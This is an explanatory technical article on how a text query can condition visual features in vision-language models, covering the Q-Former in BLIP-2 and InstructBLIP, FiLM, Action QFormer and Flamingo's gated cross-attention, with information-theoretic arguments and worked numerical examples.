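# Query-conditioned visual encoding: how a text query shapes what multimodal models extract from an image

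## What does it mean for a question to shape visual features?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a text query, usually a question or an instruction, and writes text in reply. Most of these models process the image in a separate network before the text comes in, so a photograph yields the same visual features whatever the query. In query-conditioned visual encoding, the query influences which information the model extracts from the image. The idea dates back at least to 2017, in work on visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions about images. Researchers have since applied it to models that use large language models.

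*Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a photograph of a dog and a man leaning on a fence, with bushes on either side, to argue for conditioning. Its example question is "What is the man leaning on?", and the answer depends on the region around the man. If the dog also wore a collar and someone asked what colour it was, the answer would depend on a few pixels at the dog's neck.

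### The standard pipeline

The usual model has three parts, which *Stateful Visual Encoders for Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out in their common form. The vision encoder, nowadays mostly a vision transformer (ViT), cuts the image into small squares called patches and computes one vector for each. These vectors are the patch features. The connector, often a linear layer or a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), maps them to the vector width that the language model accepts, and in many models it also reduces their number. Its outputs are the visual tokens. The language model receives the visual tokens and the embedded words of the question as one sequence and generates the answer. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole as a composition of functions, which in slightly simpler notation is

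$$\mathrm{VLM}(I, q) = \mathrm{LM}\big([\,C(E(I));\ T(q)\,]\big)$$

where $I$ is the image, $q$ the text query, $E$ the vision encoder, $C$ the connector and $T$ the word embedding, and the square brackets join the two sequences. The question appears once, inside $T$. Nothing in $C(E(I))$ depends on it, and that is what query-independent means.

LLaVA, an open model of this kind, turns the photograph into 576 patch features (a grid of 24 by 24) of 1,024 numbers each in the version that Li and colleagues examined. Its connector then converts each feature into a visual token of 4,096 numbers. These steps are identical for the fence question and the collar question, so a server could compute the visual tokens once and reuse them. The words of the question enter only after this. For the fence question, the language model can draw on the many visual tokens around the man. For the collar question,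 it needs the one or two tokens that cover the dog's neck. If those tokens encode fur and grass but not the collar's colour, no later layer can recover it, and the answer has to come from something else, such as how often collars are red in the training data.

Some connectors compress the image more than LLaVA's does. Qwen2.5-VL merges every four neighbouring patch features into one, which reduces 576 visual tokens to 144, and Idefics2 passes on only 64. Most models still have a separate vision encoder, but *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) names Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL as public examples of models without one. The same study found that adding a frozen encoder in front of an otherwise identical decoder lowers the loss only when the arrangement of the image is intact, and that the gain comes mostly from helping the model read text in images.

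### Attention, and three things called "query"

The language model draws on visual tokens through attention, the central operation of the transformer. The standard formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. For two sequences of vectors $X$ and $Y$ it reads

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V, \qquad Q = XW_Q,\quad K = YW_K,\quad V = YW_V.$$

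Each position in $X$ produces an attention query, and each position in $Y$ produces a key and a value. The layer takes the dot product of every attention query with every key to measure how well they match. It divides these scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the key length, because very large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient. For each position in $X$, the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values in $Y$ under those weights. This is called self-attention when $X$ and $Y$ are the same sequence and cross-attention when they differ.

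The direction of cross-attention determines whether the visual features change. If $X$ is the text and $Y$ the image, the text positions gather visual information and the visual features stay the same, as in Flamingo, a vision-language model from 2022. *Steerable Visual Representations* (Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) instead makes $X$ the image and $Y$ the text, so each patch vector takes in information from the words, which changes the visual features.

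The vocabulary is confusing because "query" can mean three things here. The text query is the question. An attention query is the projection $Q$ in the formula. Learned query vectors are trained inputs to the Q-Former, a connector that uses a small fixed set of them (32 in BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP) to collect information from the image. These vectors are parameters, so they are the same for every image and every question. In the layers of Ruthardt and colleagues, the image patches supply the attention queries, and the text query supplies only the keys and values.

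### Three places where the question can act

*Question Aware Vision Transformer for Multimodal Reasoning* (Ganz, Kittenplon and colleagues, 2024) describes the change as a step from $\mathcal{V}(I)$, which encodes the image alone, to $\mathcal{V}(I\,|\,Q)$, which encodes the image given the question. In the notation of the pipeline, $E(I)$ becomes $E(I, q)$. A simple test is to keep the image, change the question and compare the vectors at some stage of the model. If they differ, the features at that stage are query-conditioned.

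The earliest place a question can take effect is inside the vision encoder, so that the patch features for the fence question and the collar question already differ when they leave it. The next is the connector, which computes different visual tokens for the two questions from the same patch features. The best-known example is InstructBLIP's instruction-aware Q-Former. The last is read-out, when the language model reads the visual tokens. In this case, called read-out selection, the visual tokens are the same for both questions and only the weights on them change.

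Flamingo uses added cross-attention layers to select which visual features to read out, while LLaVA does this through ordinary self-attention over the joint sequence of image and text. Evidence that a model attends to different image regions for different questions therefore doesn't show that its visual features are query-conditioned. Language models usually mask attention so that no position can draw on later ones. With this mask, if the image comes before the question in a LLaVA-style model, the vectors at the visual positions stay the same whatever the question, through every layer of the language model.

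A question sometimes has to do more than pick the right patches, as an example from *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (Mao, Lin and Chu, 2026) shows. One can ask what colour a car is, what make it is, or whether it is clean. All three questions concern the same region, so a box around the car cannot distinguish them. Read-out selection is more flexible than a box, since different attention heads can pick up different components of the same vector, but it still passes on only what the vector contains.

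Being frozen and being query-independent are separate properties of a vision encoder. An encoder is frozen if training leaves its weights unchanged, and query-independent if its output for an image doesn't depend on the question. LLaVA keeps its vision encoder frozen and Qwen2.5-VL continues to train its own, but as Li and colleagues note, the prompt has no effect on the visual embeddings in either model. Ruthardt and colleagues freeze every original weight of the ViT, add 21 million parameters in new layers, and obtain features that vary with the text. Thirukovalluru and colleagues both train the encoder and condition it.

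### In what sense the pathway is top-down

In the study of human vision, "top-down" refers to the influence of goals and expectations on perception. Ruthardt and colleagues draw the comparison explicitly, noting that a verbal cue can change how a person parses an image. The comparison holds insofar as the content of a sentence changes how the network processes pixels, but the network has no feedback loop. A text encoder processes the question first, its output enters the vision layers as an additional input, and the computation then runs once from start to finish. Later visual layers send nothing back to earlier ones, and the image does not change the encoding of the question. In the encoder of Thirukovalluru and colleagues, the attention pattern enforces this one-way flow because image positions can attend to text positions but not the reverse. Older systems processed the question word by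 word with a recurrent network, but only the text side was recurrent.

### Origins: modulating a convolutional network

*Modulating early visual processing by language* (de Vries, Strub and colleagues, 2017) was motivated partly by neuroscientific evidence that hearing a word alters early visual signals in the brain. An image network such as ResNet normalises each of its feature maps, then rescales and shifts it. In the paper's method, conditional batch normalisation, a small network uses the question to predict a change to each scale and shift, while all the original weights stay frozen. Accuracy on a visual question answering benchmark rose from 58.05% to 60.82%, over a baseline that already used the question to weight image regions at read-out. Fine-tuning the same scales and shifts without the question gave 58.98%, so about 1.8 points came with the conditioning. The evidence for the paper's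 emphasis on *early* processing is weaker. In its ablation, conditioning the last two of the four stages raised validation accuracy from 56.12% to 58.29%, and adding the first two raised it only to 58.56%.

A few months later, *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) generalised the operation. A FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) layer replaces a feature map $F$ with $\gamma F + \beta$, where a network computes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the question. The layer can amplify, negate or switch off a feature map, and it need not follow a normalisation step. In the paper's model, the question influenced the visual pipeline only through $\gamma$ and $\beta$. On CLEVR, a set of multi-step questions about rendered geometric objects, the model had an error rate of 2.3%, down from 4.5% for the previous best method without extra supervision. Although $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the same at every location,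 the network's final features came mostly from areas near the objects in the question, because the amplified features were present there. *iGVLM* (2026) applies the approach to a transformer, using an embedding of the instruction to modulate the normalisation in every block of a frozen vision encoder.

### What conditioning could add: an information argument

A language model can already select among visual tokens, so it is not obvious why the question should also influence how the image is encoded. In *Bear the Query in Mind*, a paper on locating objects from descriptions, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compare the standard order, in which the image is encoded without the query, to asking a person to memorise a picture and then find something in it from memory. This comparison can be made precise using information theory.

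The mutual information of two random variables, $\mathrm{MI}(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$, is the amount by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. If $Z = g(Y)$, then $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, and the data-processing inequality gives $\mathrm{MI}(X;Z) \le \mathrm{MI}(X;Y)$. Tulsiani (2025), *Information and Coding Theory*, proves this by noting that knowing $Y$ is the same as knowing both $Y$ and $g(Y)$, and that discarding $Y$ while keeping $g(Y)$ cannot reduce uncertainty about $X$.

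Now fix a question $q$. The output of a question-aware connector, $f(E(I), q)$, is then a function of $E(I)$ alone, and so

$$\mathrm{MI}\big(I;\, f(E(I), q)\big) \le \mathrm{MI}\big(I;\, E(I)\big).$$

The same bound applies to any single fact about the image, such as the colour of the collar, and to the output of every later layer. Ganz and colleagues make this point informally against InstructBLIP, whose Q-Former gets its image information only from the encoder's output and so cannot recover what the encoder missed. A conditioned encoder $E(I, q)$ works from the pixels rather than from $E(I)$, so $\mathrm{MI}(I; E(I))$ does not limit the information it can carry.

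Fixing $q$ matters because a question can itself contain information about the image. For example, a question about the colour of the dog's collar implies that the picture contains a dog with a collar. If the question varies with the image, the visual tokens $f(E(I), q)$ can therefore carry more information about the image than $E(I)$ does, even if the model extracts nothing more from the pixels.

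A toy example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an image contains eight independent facts, its encoding has room for two, and each question asks about one fact, with all eight equally likely. A fixed encoding has to keep the same two facts for every question, so it contains the answer to a quarter of them. An encoding conditioned on the question can keep the relevant fact each time, so it contains the answer to all of them.

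The pipeline has two bottlenecks, and the toy case extends to both. We can suppose that the patch features retain four of the eight facts and that the visual tokens have room for two. We also assume that any module that receives the question makes the best possible use of it, and that a conditioned encoder puts the relevant fact where the connector will pass it on.

| Earliest place where the question acts | Facts available for selection | Questions served |
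|---|---|---|
| Read-out | 2 | 1/4 |
| Connector | 4 | 1/2 |
| Vision encoder | 8 | all |

This somewhat understates what a fixed code can do, because it doesn't have to store each fact separately. Suppose the eight facts are yes-or-no, each equally likely to be true, and the code again has two one-bit slots. Storing two facts and guessing the rest gives 62.5% correct answers. Splitting the facts into two groups of four and storing the majority answer for each group gives 68.75%. A fixed code can thus hold partial information about many facts, and in practice a query-independent encoder probably does a good deal of this.

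With $m$ facts and room for $k$ of them, the fixed code covers a fraction $k/m$ of the questions, so the advantage of conditioning is $1 - k/m$. In the example, this advantage falls from three quarters at $k = 2$ to a half at $k = 4$ and zero at $k = 8$. If more visual tokens mean more room, the advantage should shrink as the number of tokens grows. It should also shrink when questions are predictable. For example, if 80% of the questions are about two of the eight facts, a fixed code that keeps those two covers 80% of the questions.

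How well this applies to real models depends on what "room" means. Mao and colleagues point to the vision encoder's inherent capacity limits, but LLaVA's image features could in principle hold every pixel. Its 576 patch features, with 1,024 numbers each, take up about 9.4 million bits at 16-bit precision, while the original 336-by-336 colour image takes up about 2.7 million. The limit must therefore lie in what the encoder learned to preserve and in what form, since the language model cannot use a detail it cannot decode. The data-processing inequality does not cover how easily information can be decoded. When Li and colleagues searched for similar bird photographs using Qwen2.5-VL's image vectors, the top result was correct in 4.23% of searches with vectors taken before the connector and 10.65% with vectors taken after it, although the connector cannot have added any information about the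 image.

So conditioning might help even where $E(I)$ contains the answer, by putting it in a more usable form, and a gain in accuracy does not prove that the fixed features lacked the information. Extra visual tokens should reduce the benefit of conditioning only to the extent that they add usable detail, as they do when a model cuts a large page into tiles and encodes each at full resolution. The benefit should then be largest for small print and other fine detail at a low token count. Consistent with this, Thirukovalluru and colleagues report larger gains on the benchmarks where the unconditioned model improves with more tiles.

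## How does an instruction-aware Q-Former use the question?

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Q-Former, a small transformer with 188 million parameters, trained to connect a frozen vision encoder to a frozen large language model. In its basic form, the Q-Former doesn't receive the question. *InstructBLIP*, released a few months later by an overlapping team, gives it the question as extra input and changes little else.

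### The Q-Former in BLIP-2

The Q-Former starts from the weights of BERT-base, a language model with 12 transformer blocks and vectors of 768 numbers. Its input is 32 learned query vectors. In every block, these vectors exchange information through self-attention. In every second block, they also take in information from the frozen patch features through cross-attention, where they supply the attention queries and the patches supply the keys and values. BERT has no cross-attention layers, so these start from random weights. After the last block, a linear layer maps the 32 outputs to the width of the language model's word embeddings, and the language model receives them ahead of the text.

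The encoder divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels on a side, and adds one summary vector for the whole image, which makes 257 patch features. With the ViT-L/14 encoder, each feature has 1,024 numbers, or 263,168 in all. The Q-Former outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 24,576 in all, which is about an eighth as many vectors and less than a tenth as many numbers. Its output stays this size even when the image is larger. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned BLIP-2 for visual question answering, they raised the resolution to 490 pixels, and the Q-Former condensed the resulting 1,226 patch features into the same 32 vectors.

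Pretraining has two stages. In the first, the Q-Former learns from captioned images without the language model. To process the captions, it has a text side that shares self-attention layers with the learned query vectors but has no cross-attention to the image. The Q-Former trains on three objectives together, each with its own attention mask.

| Objective | Learned query vectors can read the text | Text can read the learned query vectors | Task |
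|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | no | no | give an image and its caption similar vectors |
| Generation | no | yes | write the caption |
| Matching | yes | yes | decide whether an image and a caption belong together |

The masks determine what the Q-Former can learn from each objective. In the generation task, the text positions have no direct access to the image, so any visual information the caption requires has to pass through the learned query vectors. In the contrastive task, the mask prevents an "information leak" in which a learned query vector reads the caption and might match it without using the image. In the matching task, the learned query vectors can read the text, and as the paper notes, their outputs then contain a mixture of image and text information. This task therefore trains the Q-Former to read text into its learned query vectors before it receives any instructions.

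The second stage attaches the frozen language model and trains the Q-Former to produce vectors from which that model can write captions. The Q-Former receives no text during this stage. For the largest model, the first stage took less than six days and the second less than three on 16 A100 GPUs. Without the first stage, accuracy on visual question answering fell sharply with both families of language model tested, and with one of them, OPT, it got worse as training went on.

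### Giving the instruction to the connector

When BLIP-2 answers questions without further training, only the language model receives the question, so the 32 visual tokens for the photograph of the man and the dog are the same for the fence question and the collar question. Li and colleagues had already made an exception for their fine-tuned question-answering models, where they also fed the question to the Q-Former so that it could steer cross-attention towards informative regions. They trained the image encoder at the same time and reported no run without the conditioning, so the result doesn't show what the question contributed.

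In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) made it standard to give the Q-Former the instruction, whatever its kind. They rewrote 26 public datasets as instructions with answers, using 10 to 15 hand-written templates for most tasks, then trained on 13 of them and tested on the other 13. They started from BLIP-2's weights and updated only the Q-Former, for at most 60,000 steps, which took under a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

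The only training signal is the language model's loss on the answer, backpropagated through the frozen language model into the Q-Former. No label indicates which patches matter for a question, so the Q-Former has to learn which patches to attend to from whether the answer became more likely. In the paper's ablation, withholding the instruction from the Q-Former lowered the score on all five held-out datasets, for both language models tested.

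### One block, step by step

Let $U$ be the 32 vectors at the learned-query positions, $P$ the vectors at the instruction's word positions, and $F = E(I)$ the patch features. At the start of the first block, $U$ holds the trained input vectors and $P$ the embedded words. The Q-Former processes the instruction itself, without a separate text encoder. A block with cross-attention does the following (normalisation omitted).

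First, the two groups attend to themselves and to each other as one sequence:

$$[\tilde U;\, \tilde P] = [U;\, P] + \mathrm{SelfAttn}\big([U;\, P]\big).$$

With an instruction of 20 tokens the sequence has 52 positions, and each learned query vector can draw on all of them. Then only the learned-query positions read the image:

$$\hat U = \tilde U + \mathrm{CrossAttn}(\tilde U,\, F).$$

Here $\tilde U$ supplies the attention queries. Because it already includes information from the words, the match between each attention query and each patch depends on the instruction. Finally, each group passes through its own feed-forward network:

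$$U' = \hat U + \mathrm{FFN}_U(\hat U), \qquad P' = \tilde P + \mathrm{FFN}_P(\tilde P).$$

Blocks without cross-attention skip the middle step. The instruction positions never read the patches directly, but in the next block they can read learned query vectors that have done so. From then on they also hold some image information, which the learned query vectors can read in turn. The patch features stay fixed throughout.

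After the last block, the model keeps the 32 outputs at the learned-query positions and discards those at the instruction positions. A linear layer projects the 32 vectors, and the language model receives them together with the original instruction. In the notation of the standard pipeline, this gives

$$\mathrm{VLM}(I,q) = \mathrm{LM}\big([\,C(E(I),\, q);\ T(q)\,]\big).$$

The question now appears twice, as it does in the equivalent formula in *Semantically Grounded QFormer for Efficient Vision Language Understanding* (Choraria, Basu and colleagues, 2023). It influences what the model collects from the image inside the connector, then specifies what to answer at the language model's input. A server can still compute the patch features once and reuse them, but it has to run the Q-Former again for each new question.

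### A worked example

A small example with invented numbers shows how the instruction affects attention. Each vector has two numbers, the first for the fence and the second for the collar. Suppose every projection leaves its vector unchanged, so each vector serves as its own attention query, key and value. The image has three patches: fence $(1,0)$, collar $(0,1)$ and bushes $(0,0)$. There is one learned query vector, $(1,1)$. Each instruction is represented by a single vector, $(3,-1)$ for "What is the man leaning on?" and $(-1,3)$ for "What colour is the collar?".

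For the fence question, self-attention computes the dot product of the learned query vector $(1,1)$ with itself, which is $1+1=2$, and with the instruction vector $(3,-1)$, which is $3-1=2$. Equal scores give equal weights, so the layer returns the average of the two vectors, $(2,0)$. Adding this to the original query vector gives $(3,1)$.

In cross-attention, $(3,1)$ has dot products of 3, 1 and 0 with the three patches. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ and applying the softmax gives weights of 0.734, 0.178 and 0.088. The weighted average of the patches is $(0.734, 0.178)$, and adding it to $(3,1)$ gives an output of $(3.734, 1.178)$. For the collar question, the same steps give these coordinates swapped, $(1.178, 3.734)$. If the Q-Former receives no instruction, as in BLIP-2, the learned query vector attends only to itself and becomes $(2,2)$.

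| Instruction in the Q-Former | After self-attention | Weights on fence, collar, bushes | Read from the image | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | 0.446, 0.446, 0.108 | (0.446, 0.446) | (2.446, 2.446) |
| Fence question | (3, 1) | 0.734, 0.178, 0.088 | (0.734, 0.178) | (3.734, 1.178) |
| Collar question | (1, 3) | 0.178, 0.734, 0.088 | (0.178, 0.734) | (1.178, 3.734) |

The instruction lets the vector put most of its attention weight on the patch relevant to the question, instead of dividing it evenly between fence and collar. The example exaggerates the need for the instruction, because a real Q-Former has 32 learned query vectors and several attention heads per layer, and some of these could specialise in fences and others in collars without access to the question.

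### What the design cannot do, and what it lets through

By the information argument, the Q-Former cannot restore what the encoder dropped. If the encoder had missed the collar in the worked example, the collar patch would also have been $(0,0)$. The collar question would still turn the learned query vector into $(1,3)$, but cross-attention would return $(0.503, 0)$, which contains no information about the collar.

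This limit matters in practice for InstructBLIP because its image encoder stays frozen and its input resolution stays at 224 pixels, even when Dai and colleagues fine-tune the model on a single dataset. At that resolution, the dog's collar may occupy part of one patch. Unlike LLaVA's visual tokens, the Q-Former's 32 outputs also have no fixed positions in the image, which matters for questions about where things are.

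The other structural consequence is text leakage, in which the visual tokens carry information from the question itself. Self-attention copies this information in, and the addition in each step preserves it. Suppose the image is blank and all three patches are $(0,0)$. Cross-attention then adds nothing, but the outputs still differ, with $(3,1)$ for the fence question and $(1,3)$ for the collar question. So if changing the question changes the vectors, the features are query-conditioned, but part or all of the difference may come from the text.

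In BLIP-2's contrastive pretraining, a mask stops text from reaching the learned query vectors. InstructBLIP deliberately lets the instruction reach them, because it could not guide them otherwise. The language model receives the question anyway, so text that leaks through these vectors gives it no new facts. However, the vectors in the visual positions are no longer purely visual, and how much text information they carry depends on training.

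For datasets whose images contain writing, Dai and colleagues also added the output of text-recognition software to the instruction. The words on a sign can then reach both the Q-Former and the language model as text, so a correct answer about the sign is weak evidence that the conditioned visual features contained those words.

### Cheaper ways to train it

BLIP-2's pretraining takes a lot of compute, and its second stage must be repeated from scratch for each new language model. Choraria and colleagues traced part of the compute to a mismatch in the second stage, which maps the Q-Former's outputs to the language model's input embeddings. Those embeddings represent individual word pieces, but the Q-Former starts as BERT, whose outputs represent meaning in context. To test this, they passed the same text through an untrained Q-Former (with BERT's weights) and through FlanT5, a language model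 with an encoder and a decoder. A linear map from the Q-Former's outputs predicted FlanT5's encoder outputs with less error than it predicted FlanT5's input embeddings.

Their version therefore skips the language model's encoder and passes the Q-Former's outputs directly to the decoder. It also gives the Q-Former the prompt encoded by FlanT5's encoder, alongside the plain prompt that InstructBLIP supplies. Without pretraining, this version reached 63.25% accuracy on VQAv2, a standard question-answering benchmark, compared with 57.72% for the ordinary Q-Former. When both were trained first on captions and then on captions and questions together, the new version scored 66.8% and the ordinary one 55.4%. In a separate ablation that removed only the encoded prompt, the version that kept it led by 5 to 6% early in question-answering training.

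These results come from a small setup, with a language model of about 240 million parameters. The baseline Q-Former also lacked the large-scale first stage of pretraining, which was essential in BLIP-2's ablation. On OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, the new model reached 38.96%, between BLIP-2 with a 6.7-billion-parameter language model (36.4%) and BLIP-2 with a 3-billion one (40.7%). But it had trained on VQAv2 questions, while those BLIP-2 models had trained only on captions. The results are therefore reasonable evidence of faster learning on a small budget, but they don't show whether the advantage would survive full pretraining.

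Reusing InstructBLIP's weights avoids most of the training. *EmoVIT* (Xie, Peng and colleagues, 2024) kept the architecture and fine-tuned only the Q-Former to recognise emotions in pictures, using instructions that GPT-4 wrote for 51,200 images. The same data improved InstructBLIP more than LLaVA, and they credit the instruction-aware Q-Former for this, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish that.

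### Video and audio: the compressor often survives without the question

A video multiplies the number of patch features by the number of frames, so compression becomes more valuable. InstructBLIP samples four frames, runs the Q-Former on each and joins the results, which gives 128 visual tokens. *HierarQ* (Azad, Vineet and Rawat, 2025) instead processes every frame. It starts from InstructBLIP's weights but uses the question earlier, with cross-attention gathering the frame features that match the prompt before the Q-Former processes a frame. It does this in two streams. One uses only the prompt's nouns for people and objects and keeps a short memory of recent frames, while the other uses the whole prompt and keeps a long, compressed memory. Each stream has its own Q-Former, and the one for the whole prompt also uses the other's outputs.

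The language model then receives 32 tokens, the same number as for a single frame, however long the video is. On LVU, a benchmark of clips one to three minutes long, HierarQ averaged 67.9%, against 61.1% for the previous best method. The memory design and the handling of the prompt both contribute to that difference, so it doesn't measure the effect of the question alone.

Here conditioning also affects what the system stores. When the memory for the whole prompt fills up, it merges features from similar neighbouring frames, and the prompt has already shaped those features. Because the stored features were selected for the first question, the system has to go through the frames again to answer a second question about the same film.

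Many other systems keep the learned query vectors but don't give the Q-Former the instruction. *MMS-LLaMA* (2025), which transcribes speech from sound and video of the speaker, assigns more learned query vectors to longer recordings and adds the instruction only at the language model's input. Since the task is always transcription, there is little for the instruction to select. *Shift-Aware Identity-Guided Latent Refinement for Referring Audio–Visual Segmentation* (2026) uses one Q-Former to compress video frames and another to compress sound, and also adds the text at the language model. *Video Understanding* (2026) compared Q-Formers with and without self-attention and chose a 12-layer pretrained one with it because self-attention relates video frames to one another, a reason unrelated to the text.

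Some audio models condition on the question by other means. In *U-SAM* (2025), the Q-Former produces outputs $Z$ without seeing the prompt. Several expert networks then process $Z$, and the prompt determines how to mix their results:

$$\phi = \sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{Expert}_i(Z), \qquad w = \mathrm{softmax}(W_r\, e_{\text{text}}),$$

where $e_{\text{text}}$ is the embedded prompt and $W_r$ a trained matrix. The weights are the same for every moment of the recording, so the prompt can favour music over speech but cannot pick out the third second. The scoring module of *AudioScorer* (2026) can do that. Each audio token reads the question through cross-attention, and a small network turns the result into a relevance score for that token. The scorer needs no learned query vectors, because the audio tokens themselves supply the attention queries.

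### Robot control: Action QFormer

*Action QFormer* (Ji, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recently applied this design outside text generation, in a vision-language-action model, which turns a camera image and a goal into robot movements. The model builds on Qwen2.5-VL. At each step it receives one camera frame and a goal such as finding the fridge, generates a short instruction such as "turn left", and predicts the next eight steps of movement. The generated instruction conditions the Q-Former.

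The module has 16 learned query vectors and four layers. With $H^S$ for the instruction's vectors and $H^I$ for the image's, layer $k$ computes

$$\tilde Q^k = \big[\mathrm{SelfAttn}^k([Q^{k-1};\, H^S])\big]_{\text{query}}, \qquad Q^k = \mathrm{CrossAttn}^k(\tilde Q^k,\, H^I).$$

Each layer processes the instruction before the image, as in InstructBLIP, but here every layer has cross-attention. The subscript means that only the learned-query positions carry over between layers, so each layer uses the same instruction vectors. Finally, the module pools its outputs and combines them with the instruction, so the movement-planning network receives the instruction twice, as InstructBLIP's language model does. The alternative in the comparison, direct fusion, applies self-attention to the image and instruction vectors together and pools the result.

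Both versions were trained in simulation and then drove a robot through real rooms, with eight runs in each of four scenarios. Direct fusion succeeded in 6 of 32 runs and Action QFormer in 18. Much of the difficulty came from the instructions the models wrote for themselves. Of the 173 that the direct-fusion model produced, 172 were out of distribution, compared with none of Action QFormer's 206. When the experimenters supplied the instructions, direct fusion succeeded in 17 runs and Action QFormer in 29. Ji and colleagues describe the gap as much smaller in this second test. The ratio did shrink, but the difference was 12 runs in both tests. In the second test, the two scenarios with large turns accounted for 10 of those 12.

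Both direct fusion and Action QFormer receive the instruction, so the experiment compares two ways of using it and has no unconditioned baseline. The paper's explanation is mainly that, under direct fusion, training on errors in predicted movement makes large changes to the pretrained model and disrupts its language ability, whereas Action QFormer's learned query vectors absorb some of those changes. In support of this, the pretrained model's internal vectors changed less with Action QFormer, and the vectors that drive the movement distinguished left from right much better, with a cosine similarity between the two directions of 0.520, compared with 0.931 under direct fusion.

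Two ablations tested how the module uses image and text. By default, the module reads image features directly from the vision encoder. When it instead read them after the language model had processed them, it lost much of its advantage in steering and in moving towards named objects, so the source of the features accounts for part of the gain. In the other ablation, the movement network received only the outputs of the 16 learned query vectors, without the second copy of the instruction. The robot's motion still looked plausible, but it no longer followed instructions reliably, so any text information in those outputs was not enough to replace the instruction.

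## How does gated cross-attention let text select visual information?

DeepMind presented Flamingo, a family of vision-language models, in April 2022, nine months before BLIP-2. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) wanted a single model that could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, so they built it for input in which images and text alternate. The question acts later in Flamingo than in an instruction-aware Q-Former, which finishes processing the image before the language model starts. Flamingo's language model uses the image while processing the text, through extra layers placed between its own.

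### From the image to 64 vectors

A frozen convolutional network turns the image into a grid of features, which the Perceiver Resampler then condenses to 64 visual tokens. The Resampler has 64 trained vectors and six transformer layers, and works much like a Q-Former that receives no instruction. For video, the model samples one frame per second, adds a trained time encoding to each frame, and condenses the whole video to 64 tokens as well.

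No text enters the resampler, so the photograph of the man and the dog yields the same 64 tokens for the fence question and the collar question. The resampler still matters for accuracy. Alayrac and colleagues tested their design choices on their smallest model, Flamingo-3B, and averaged its results on five benchmarks, each as a percentage of the state of the art. The full model scored 70.7, compared with 66.7 when a plain transformer replaced the resampler and 66.6 when an MLP did.

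### The gated layer

Let $x$ be the vectors at the text positions and $Z$ the 64 visual tokens. Each added block computes

$$y = x + \tanh(a)\,\mathrm{CrossAttn}(x, Z), \qquad x' = y + \tanh(b)\,\mathrm{FFN}(y),$$

and passes $x'$ to the next frozen layer of the language model. The text supplies the attention queries and the image supplies the keys and values. The gates $a$ and $b$ are single trained numbers. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) sets out, one scales the cross-attention and the other the feed-forward step, and each block has its own pair.

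Both gates start at zero. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the new block initially adds nothing, so the model gives exactly the same output as the original language model. Without the gates, the new layers' random initial weights would immediately disturb the vectors that the frozen layers learned to process. When Alayrac and colleagues removed the gates, the overall score fell from 70.7 to 66.5 and training became unstable.

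A block that contributes nothing can still learn. For a training loss $L$, the gradient for the gate is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \big(1 - \tanh^2 a\big)\left\langle \frac{\partial L}{\partial y},\ \mathrm{CrossAttn}(x, Z)\right\rangle,$$

where the brackets denote a dot product summed over all text positions. At $a = 0$ the first factor is one, so the gate moves as soon as the cross-attention output points in a direction that would raise or lower the loss. The gradient for the weights inside the cross-attention carries a factor of $\tanh(a)$, which is zero at the first step. Those weights therefore start to learn only once the gate has opened slightly.

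In the Q-Former example, cross-attention for the collar question returned $(0.178, 0.734)$, where the second number represents the collar. If cross-attention returned the same vector at a text position in Flamingo, the gate would scale it as follows.

| $a$ | $\tanh(a)$ | Added to the text vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | (0.018, 0.073) |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | (0.082, 0.339) |
| 1 | 0.762 | (0.136, 0.559) |
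| 2 | 0.964 | (0.172, 0.708) |

The ratio between collar and fence is the same in every row where the gate is open. After training, $a$ is the same for every image, question and word. It determines how strongly a layer contributes, while the attention weights determine which visual information the layer uses.

The number of added blocks depends on the model's size. Flamingo-3B has one for each of its 24 language-model layers, the 9B model has one for every fourth layer (10 in all), and the 80B model has one for every seventh (12 in all). With only a single block in the middle, the 3B model's overall score fell to 59.8. With a block at every fourth layer, it scored 68.8, and each training step took 1.02 seconds instead of 1.74. Attending to the image at several layers thus gives most of the benefit of doing so at every layer.

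### Only the attention weights change

For one attention head, text position $t$ receives

$$r_t = \sum_{j=1}^{64} w_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad w_{tj} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_t W_Q)\cdot(z_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad v_j = z_j W_V.$$

The visual tokens $z_j$ are query-independent, so the keys $z_j W_K$ and the values $v_j$ are the same for the fence question and the collar question. This is read-out selection because the question changes only the attention query $x_t W_Q$, which sets the weights each head uses to average the same 64 values.

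Repeated selection can let the model look things up in several steps, because each layer has its own projections and the text vectors carry forward what earlier layers extracted. To answer a question about the colour of the thing a man is leaning on, the model could find the fence in one layer and use that result to look up its colour in a later one. The text vectors then combine words with image content that depends heavily on the question, but the 64 visual tokens stay the same.

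A hard case makes the limit exact. Take two photographs $I_1$ and $I_2$ that differ only in the colour of the dog's collar, red in one and blue in the other, and suppose the resampler turns both into the same 64 tokens. For any question, the first added block then receives the same $x$ and the same $Z$ in both cases and returns the same result. The next layer therefore also receives identical input, and so does every layer after it. The first word of the answer has the same probabilities for both photographs, and so does each later word given the words before it. In short,

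$$Z(I_1) = Z(I_2) \;\Rightarrow\; p(\text{answer}\,|\,I_1, q) = p(\text{answer}\,|\,I_2, q) \quad \text{for every } q.$$

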